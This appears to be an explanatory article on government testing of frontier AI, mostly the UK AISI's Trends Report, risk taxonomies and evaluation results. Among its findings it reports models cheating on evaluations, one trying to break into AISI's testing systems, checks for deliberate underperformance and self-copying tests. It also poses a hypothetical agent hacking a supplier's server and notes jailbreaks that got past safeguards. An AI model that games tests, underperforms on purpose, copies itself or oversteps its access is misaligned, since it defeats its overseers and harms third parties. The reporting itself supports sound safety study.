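# Government reports on frontier AI risk and how other states and international forums respond

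## What is a government report on frontier AI risk?

Since 2023, several governments have tested the most capable AI models themselves, and some have published their findings. One example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government released on 18 December 2025. AISI is a state research body that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its report covers two years of work on more than 30 AI systems, including their hacking ability, their knowledge of biology and chemistry, how long they can work without human guidance, and how easily attackers can get around their safeguards. The report (D'Cruz, Pearson et al., 2025) lists at least 40 authors, including Jade Leung, who was then both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

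The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its Frontier AI Trends Report for governments, companies and the public. In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), UK officials promised to use the findings to inform policy and in their daily dealings with AI companies, security agencies and other countries. In the accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government said the report makes no policy recommendations.

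Most of the evidence comes from AISI's own tests. Unless otherwise noted, AISI ran each task ten times on each model, averaged the results and plotted the best score so far against time. It did not name the models or companies, and it withheld details of the most hazardous tasks to prevent misuse. Officials in other countries can therefore see the trend but cannot rerun the tests, so they have to decide how far to trust AISI.

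Nearly all these documents share a few terms. General-purpose AI is AI that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind today's chatbots. The term appears in EU law and in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many countries support. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023, the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) recorded the government's definition of it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition has no fixed threshold, so a model stops counting as frontier AI as better ones arrive. A 2023 warning about frontier AI therefore concerns much weaker systems than a 2026 warning, even where the words are identical. An official evaluation is a test of an AI model that a government body or its contractor runs. Companies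 also test their own models and publish the results, but those tests are not official evaluations.

### Capability, threat and risk

The UK government described the Trends Report as an account of what AI systems can do in controlled tests, not a prediction or "an assessment of real-world AI risks today".

This disclaimer relies on distinctions between capability, threat and risk that many public statements about AI blur. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Threat is who would use the model to do harm, and with what intentions and resources. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. A test measures capability directly, but using it to assess threat or risk requires further assumptions.

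AISI's work on safeguards shows how many assumptions it can take to estimate risk from a finding about capability. Its testers posed as attackers and, in every system they tried, found a way to extract answers that the developer had trained the model to refuse, including answers about biological misuse. AISI cautions that a model's compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because the score does not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need to know whether anyone who intends to build a biological weapon is using such a model, whether that person lacks knowledge rather than a laboratory, materials or patience, and how many people an attack would harm.

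Test scores may overstate what a model would achieve outside the laboratory, where cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting it into other systems limit its use. They may also understate it, because AISI often has no access to the tools for retraining a model, does not give models as much computing time as they could use, and does not always build custom software around them. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the software around a single model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself had not changed.

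The scheme needs adjusting for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. There may be no human attacker, so assessing the threat means asking whether the model would escape human control without being asked to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this separately from ability. It measured whether models could perform simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. AISI warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on the copying tasks would not show that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously, or that it would succeed.

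### Five kinds of document

Governments and their advisers publish several kinds of document on frontier AI, and quotations from them are easily confused. Test results are the narrowest kind. NIST, the US standards agency, records that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026. An evaluation like this is the best evidence of what a particular model can do on particular tasks, but it doesn't cover who intends to use the model, and it goes out of date quickly. The Trends Report covered models released by October 2025 and estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled roughly every eight months. In 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

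Intelligence and cyber threat assessments start with the people who might do harm. One British government paper from October 2023 assessed the security risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) up to 2025. Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK a discussion paper* (2023) reproduces its main judgements. The analysts expected digital harms, including cyber-attacks, fraud and impersonation, to be the most likely to occur and to have the highest impact in that period. They called the overall risk significant. These are statements about risk in the proper sense because they give a likelihood, an impact and a date, but they are judgements, not measurements. Analysts in this field often rely on secret information, and readers then cannot check how much of a conclusion rests on it.

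A policy paper sets out what a government or agency wants. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, about the practices that AI developers should follow. AISI argued that progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now arise while a model is still in development. It added that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Such a paper shows the direction of a government's policy, but readers have to go back to the tests to check its factual claims.

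In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of legislators calls witnesses, publishes their testimony and draws conclusions, to which ministers are expected to reply. The committee doesn't run tests either, so its technical conclusions can be no better than the testimony. An inquiry does put on record what companies, scientists and ministers claim, and it can show that a country's legislators do not share the priorities of its executive. In February 2024, for example, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and told the government that it had moved too far towards a narrow concern with high-stakes safety.

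International scientific syntheses review existing research. One example is the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, more than 100 specialists contributed, from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the writers kept editorial independence and made no specific policy recommendations. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) presents the report as evidence for decision-makers. A synthesis can establish where experts agree, where they disagree and how strong the evidence is. However, it can only be as current as the studies it reviews, and the field changes a lot in a year.

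### From a discussion paper to permanent institutes

The three British papers of October 2023, described at the time in Public Sector Executive's *UK Govt launches report into of risks of AI*, came before any of the institutes. The main one, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park the following month, and it carried a notice that it did not represent government policy. Its reviewers ranged from Bengio to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. The government said that they had only commented and that the paper did not represent their views. GO-Science, which wrote the paper on future risks, summarised what people outside government knew, using published research and conversations with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023.

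On 2 November 2023 the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, founded that April, into the AI Safety Institute, which let the government investigate frontier AI risks itself. The same month, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

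Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. (The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) incorrectly gives January.) The government told the UK Parliament that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. The US Department of Commerce also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies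 by foreign governments". CAISI is therefore responsible for both producing American test results and defending American companies abroad, which other states have reason to keep in mind when they read its findings.

By October 2026 the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published evaluations carry the older name, CAISI. The duties listed on NIST's CAISSI page are close to those the Commerce Department listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name does not mean that the center now studies superhuman machines.

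Publication lagged behind testing. When the Trends Report appeared, AISI said it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Exceptions included a joint test of an unreleased model, which the British and American institutes announced before either had dropped "safety" from its name. The Trends Report kept every system anonymous, but by spring 2026 AISI was publishing results for a named model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

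The United States may be moving the other way. On 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list of the centre's publications includes two newer items under the CAISSI name. One is a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. Both are guidance, and neither reports how a model performed.

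Since July 2026, AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It used to sit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's functions among others. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, and the AI Security Institute page on the government's website also places it there. AISI's own website still named the old department in October. Some accounts instead name the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new central office that houses the core Cabinet Office functions and an AI Taskforce, but the fact sheet does not list AISI among its parts.

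The American centre has also moved closer to its head of government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber directors. ABC News found that this arrangement raised concerns about independence. Being close to the head of government may help a testing body get officials to listen, but it also gives foreign readers a reason to ask whether politicians influenced what it published.

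### Who receives the findings, and what they can do with them

Besides the two institutes, a handful of bodies handle this evidence regularly:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and can evaluate models itself.
- The G7 is a forum of seven large advanced economies, in which the EU also takes part.
- The G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union; its leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Britain holds the presidency in 2027.
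- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects data on AI policy from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.
- The United Nations is the only one of these forums to which nearly every state belongs.

A government that reads another government's findings can respond in four ways. It adopts a finding when it changes something of its own as a result, such as a law, an institution or a test that companies must pass. It repeats a finding when its ministers or diplomats cite it in a speech or a communiqué but the government changes nothing. It disputes a finding when it challenges the evidence, the method or the good faith of the testers. It ignores a finding when it does none of these.

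A government's public silence about a report is hard to interpret, because its security services may still be studying the report closely. AISI worked mostly through private channels for two years. A government can also accept a finding but reject the remedy that others propose. The American centre's duties include both testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and resisting foreign regulation. These positions are compatible, since the United States can agree with other governments about the dangers and still disagree about what to do. Better tests alone would not settle that disagreement.

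## How do governments classify the risks?

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named classes. A government needs one before it can divide work among its agencies or decide which tests to pay for. The choice of classes also affects which risks get measured. If a testing body's list has no heading for job losses, for example, its staff are unlikely to measure them.

Five official schemes come up often: a 2023 British paper, the International AI Safety Report, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and the US government's priorities for CAISI. The schemes serve different purposes, so categories with the same name can cover different risks.

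### The five schemes

The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper grouped risks under three headings. Societal harms covered a degraded information environment, labour market disruption, and bias. Misuse covered people deliberately using AI for cyber-attacks, disinformation, or biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control could happen if people handed over so many decisions to AI systems that they could not easily take them back, or if the systems themselves acted to gain influence. The paper also listed "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make many risks worse, such as the lack of safety standards and the concentration of market power among a few developers.

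The Bletchley summit took up only part of this list. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, it would focus on misuse and loss of control. The government pointed to existing work on other harms at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and said it did not mean to minimise the wider risks to society.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks into three classes by how the harm comes about. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, for example when people who rely on AI stop thinking critically. The previous edition, from January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these to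 concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, consider the broader effects. It also warns that the three classes overlap and don't cover every risk.

The EU's scheme is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. It names four systemic risks:

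- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Every signatory's list includes these four risks. Each company must also look for other risks of five broad types: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples given include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power, and non-human welfare.

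The first edition of China's AI safety governance framework separated risks inherent in the technology, such as those from models and algorithms, from risks that arise when people apply it, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version keeps the overall structure, refines the classification and adds principles for grading risks. The framework is also meant for readers abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists cooperation through multilateral bodies among the framework's aims, and the Chinese regulator published it in both English and Chinese.

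A newer scheme comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses five classes: misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structural risks (such as effects on jobs and education); and catastrophic and existential risks. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group behind it, which included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as British and French experts. The classification represents no country's position, so it cannot be treated as the official framework. But it shows that a China-convened group was willing to put loss of control in a separate class, together with self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The group judged that the first three classes were already causing substantial harm, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained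 poorly understood.

The American list is written as a set of tasks, not a taxonomy, but it works as one because it specifies what CAISI should look for. NIST directs the centre's attention to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre must also look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and assess the state of international competition in AI. None of the other four schemes counts a country's place in that competition as a risk.

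| Scheme | Main classes | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control | Whether the harm comes from wider social effects, bad actors or the weakening of human control |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | How the harm comes about |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Whether the most advanced models could cause harm on a large scale |
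| China's framework | Inherent risks; application risks (2024 edition, refined and graded in 2025) | Whether the problem lies in the technology or in its use |
| CAISI's priorities | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical weapons; weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Whether US national security is at stake |

### Two official meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues describe systemic risks as resulting from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Under EU law, a risk is systemic if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model.

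The EU Code and the International AI Safety Report use the term "systemic risk" differently. If a model helped a novice make a nerve agent, the EU Code would class that as a systemic risk, under the first of its four headings. The International AI Safety Report would class it as malicious use, however many people it might kill. The first systemic risk in the report is to the labour market. The report found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A company following the EU Code could consider such job losses as a risk to economic security, but they would count as systemic only if they were specific to frontier capabilities. They might not be, because older and cheaper models may well be good enough to replace a junior copywriter.

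The EU's definition of systemic risk also limits who has to act. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties concerning systemic risk, because so few build frontier models. Job losses caused by many employers using many models can't be traced to such a small group of companies.

Bengio and colleagues note the different meanings of "systemic risk" in a footnote, but officials tend to leave out footnotes when they summarise a report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* simply gives labour market risks as an example of systemic risk. An official who used the term that way in a meeting with the EU AI Office would be referring to jobs, while the EU's own list of systemic risks begins with weapons. The EU also took time to settle on a meaning. *EU's general purpose AI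 code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says the drafters "seesawed" on the definition.

### One break-in, classified five ways

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks using software tools, to tidy up a customer database. The agent lacks a password, so it exploits a flaw in a supplier's server, takes the password and finishes the job. Nobody asked it to touch the server, and the company hears about the break-in from the supplier.

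An official using the British headings of 2023 would have to split the case between misuse and loss of control. The UK government put cyber-attacks under misuse, including those that future systems might carry out autonomously, but that heading is about bad actors, and there are none here. Cyber offence also appears under loss of control, as a capability that AI systems could use to obtain money, computing resources or access to critical infrastructure. That heading fits if the agent was trying to increase its own influence, but fits badly if it merely took a reckless shortcut to finish its task. Officials gave ordinary unreliability no heading of its own because they counted it among the cross-cutting factors.

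The break-in fits most clearly into the categories of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. They list agent failures under malfunctions, and note that people have fewer chances to intervene before an agent causes harm. They reserve loss of control for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The break-in is a reliability failure because the company can still switch its agent off.

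Even so, a reader who wanted to know how likely such a break-in is would need two parts of the report. The section on malicious use has the evidence on how well AI finds software flaws, including a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The section on malfunctions has the evidence on how often agents stray from their instructions, though the report describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised. The same break-in would be a deliberate attack if a stranger had caused it by hiding instructions on a web page that the agent read.

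Two of the EU Code's four named risks partly fit this case. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, but this attack hit only one supplier's server. Loss of control means losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The company could still shut the agent down but had plainly failed to direct it reliably. The EU's wording could therefore cover a case that is far too mild to count as loss of control in the International AI Safety Report. The Code also lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous, which includes acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. The agent's conduct fits that description and is therefore a source of systemic risk, but one break-in would probably not have a significant impact on the EU market. It might if thousands of companies were running a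 model with the same tendency.

Chinese officials using the 2024 division would have to ask where the fault lies. The agent's readiness to exploit a flaw is an inherent risk because it comes from the model, while the company's decision to let the agent act freely on a network is an application risk. Most failures of this kind involve both, so officials would probably divide responsibility between the developer and the company that used the agent. This is useful because each could have prevented the break-in in a different way.

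CAISI's priorities cover only half of the case. The centre tests cybersecurity capabilities, which include the skill of finding and exploiting a flaw. But its list has no obvious place for the fact that nobody asked for the break-in, unless the model is foreign. NIST tells the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Officials could use that line to investigate a Chinese model that broke into the server, but the list covers only the hacking skill of an American model that did the same. The staff have some freedom, because the list of demonstrable risks begins with "such as". The centre's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is also behaviour that nobody requested.

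Officials could avoid much of this trouble by recording the event before they classify it. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. That definition covers the break-in whatever the agent's motive, as long as the supplier was harmed. But few governments are ready to do this. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the group examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

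### From "safety" to "security"

"Safety" usually covers accidents as well as attacks, whereas "security" suggests an adversary. In 2025 Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names and narrowed the institutes' scope towards deliberate harm. The dangers that British ministers listed for AISI, such as cyber-attacks and fraud, all normally involve someone who intends harm. The list did not include bias and job losses, which the government had classed as societal harms in 2023.

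AISI kept studying loss of control after it was renamed, although that risk doesn't fit well under "security". Its new name therefore doesn't describe all of its work. The American list doesn't mention loss of control.

The American change had a different political purpose. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the administration's complaint that censorship and regulation had long gone on "under the guise" of national security. The administration then gave the new centre a remit that was mostly about national security. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because the centre's agreements with companies and the standards it helps industry develop are all voluntary, and it can cite the word "demonstrable" as a reason to leave more speculative dangers alone.

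Framing the risks as "security" also changes who is seen as needing protection. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* says the centre's task under America's AI Action Plan is to help protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. This places AI developers among the possible victims, whereas the British paper of 2023 treated them mainly as a source of risk, because competition might lead them to neglect safety. A tester with that task has good reason to look for weaknesses that a foreign spy could exploit, and less reason to ask whether a company is releasing its models too quickly.

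### What the choice of classes decides

The way a government classifies risks most directly affects what it tests. The recent work NIST lists for the American centre closely follows the centre's remit. It includes work on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), the draft on measuring uplift, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The list includes nothing on hiring, wages or discrimination. Attention can also be uneven within a class. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators had studied chemical risks less than biological ones, although governments usually name the two together.

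How a government classifies a risk also helps decide which agency leads. NIST names the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the centre's partners. If officials had classed AI mainly as a danger to workers or consumers, they would have needed the Department of Labor or the consumer protection authorities. China's framework comes from a cybersecurity standards committee, which released it during the country's National Cybersecurity Week.

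Even when a risk is clearly classified, it may be unclear who should lead the response. The think tank IFP describes what happened in Washington after Anthropic released its AI model Mythos. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. Everyone could agree that hacking was a cybersecurity risk, but they had not settled who should get the model first.

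Nobody in the system has to examine harms that fall outside the classes. Critics complain that national-security lists omit bias, labour and the concentration of power, which affect far more people today than AI-assisted weapons do. This objection is as old as the official reports. In 2023 the UK government acknowledged that some experts thought a focus on loss of control distracted from present harms, and the House of Lords committee made a related criticism the following year. Governments with other priorities have reason to share the objection. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. He also mentioned concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although the report has no section on it.

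Concentration of power is perhaps the most awkward omission, because the British paper had set out how it might happen. Training a frontier model is so expensive that small companies struggle to compete. An early leader can pull further ahead by learning from its users' data and using its own AI to speed up its research. Officials warned that this could reduce consumer choice, increase surveillance and erode democratic norms. The competition CAISI has to assess is between countries.

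Defenders of a narrow remit reply that it makes testing possible. A tester can give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes, but a small team that tried to measure every social effect of AI would measure none of them well. This is a good argument for leaving out labour and concentration of power, because no laboratory test of a model can show how many people will lose their jobs or whether one company will dominate a market. Economists and competition authorities have better tools for studying both.

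Governments that leave bias out of their risk classifications cannot defend the choice by saying that bias is too hard to measure. A tester can send a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers, and the EU drafters list discriminatory bias among the tendencies of a model. Biological weapons risk is hard to test for. Bengio and colleagues report that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and that law and ethics restrict them. Governments test for biological risk anyway, because an attack could kill a great many people. That may be a sound reason to put it first, but it is a judgement about severity.

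## How do governments test frontier models, and what have they found?

The most capable models run on their developers' computers, so a government that wants to test one usually needs the developer's cooperation. The developer gives AISI a connection to a version of the model, sometimes before the public can use it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, AISI can also switch off the filters that stop the public from using a model for hacking. Otherwise, refusals would hide what the model can do. However, AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of one analysis.

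The testers then pick a threat and break it down into skills they can test. In AISI's cyber work, the threat is often an attacker who already has access to part of a company's network and wants to take over the rest. AISI tests the necessary skills one at a time with puzzles, in which the model must break into a small simulated system to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's full set of 96 puzzles, which has four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI also builds larger simulations, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can combine these skills. One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

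In biology and chemistry, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models more than 280 open-ended questions per subject and has them write laboratory instructions, which it scores out of ten. A score below five means the instructions lack something essential. Staff checked some of the instructions in a laboratory to see whether the scores were valid. AISI also runs human uplift studies, in which one group of people works with a model and another has only the internet.

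A language model on its own only produces text. To work as an agent, it needs a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and use other tools. With AISI's best scaffold, a model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text it had needed with an ordinary scaffold. Testers also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that it can use on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million increased the length of hacking task that the best models could reliably complete from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers stopped the model too soon.

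A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes. AISI timed people on over a third of its cyber puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Other experts might have been faster or slower, and few people have tried the longest puzzles.

Scoring is simple when the answer is a flag, because software can check it. For open-ended answers, AISI uses other language models as judges, which it also has to check. Staff also read the records of what the model did, because a pass or a fail can mislead. AISI has explained that a bug in the test can make a model fail a task it could have solved. Cheating can make a model pass without solving the task as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model monitored for cheating attempted it at least some of the time,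 for example by searching the internet for the solution. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a puzzle impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

AISI reviews the records by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised a published score. A tester who has only a few days before a release may have to skip some of this review.

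Different readers get different amounts of detail about the results. Developers learn of weaknesses so that they can fix them. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also mentions that the institute (AISI) works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security. AISI uses its measurements of hacking ability to help governments prepare, and the NCSC uses some of the lessons to advise businesses. The public usually gets average scores, a description of the method and, since 2026, often the name of the model.

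Much less is public about American testing of American models. The AI Security Institute lists two pre-release tests it ran with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies found that the leading American closed models were better at hacking than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the recent model tests NIST lists for CAISI are of Chinese systems. A foreign official who wants government results on American models therefore has to rely mainly on Britain.

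### What the Trends Report found

The table shows the best result at each date for the Trends Report's main series, except in the last row, which compares only two systems.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking puzzles solved | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of hacking puzzle solved half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
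| Software tasks solved that take a person over an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | 42%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-copying tasks solved | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Biology answers compared with experts' | 40% worse, 2022 | 60% better, 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

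AISI gives two starting figures for the first row, under 9% in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024, so accounts of it differ. AISI also defines apprentice level as less than a year's experience in its list of milestones but as one to three years in its glossary. The rise is large either way. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level puzzle, which usually requires at least ten years' experience.

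The result in the biology row is less impressive than it can sound, because AISI's experts, most of them with PhDs, scored only 38% on these questions, which AISI had made hard on purpose. A model that does 60% better scores about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). The best models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry, where the experts had scored 48%, later that year. The models' lead was larger on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. Experts scored 44% on these, and the best models scored a little over 80%, which is almost 90% higher.

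Uplift studies give better evidence than question-answering tests of whether a model can help somebody do the work. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a plan for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for instance, about 34% of the model group would have.

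In other AISI studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence, because persistent people may both use the model more and do better in the laboratory. In 2025, the models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them into a complete design.

Results on autonomy were also uneven. The self-copying figure comes from 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's test set. The best models did well on early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but badly on later ones, such as keeping a copy running on another machine. A model trying to copy itself in the real world would have to complete all the steps in order without anybody noticing.

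The 40-fold increase in the last row of the table could easily mislead. It shows only that one well-defended system was much harder to break than another released six months earlier, when the request concerned biological misuse. Protection against other kinds of misuse was often much weaker, and some recent systems could be broken with simple, widely known methods. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more, which is encouraging for governments that want to press companies to improve.

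AISI also studied effects on the public. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation, and training a model to persuade helped more than making it larger. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used ordinary internet search. AISI noted that other studies had reached different conclusions.

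### How the figures changed in 2026

The Trends Report's findings on hacking became outdated fastest. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. A year earlier, no model had solved any. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

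AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version could not complete, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the time it takes for the length of hacking tasks models can complete to double, from eight months to 4.7. The new estimate is measured from late 2024 and is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend.

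If models can now complete tasks that take an expert one hour, and that length doubles every eight months, they will complete tasks of about 2.8 hours after a year and 8 hours after two. If it doubles roughly every five months, the figures are about 5.3 hours and 28 hours. A minister who planned defences around the Trends Report's eight-month estimate would be badly behind after two years if the faster trend held.

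AISI has two good reasons to trust the faster estimate of 4.7 months. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR, a non-profit that independently tests AI systems, also has results for general software tasks that imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

The estimate also depends on how much text the testers let a model use. AISI's trend uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million, because newer models gain more from a higher limit. Doubling times from two institutes are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same limit.

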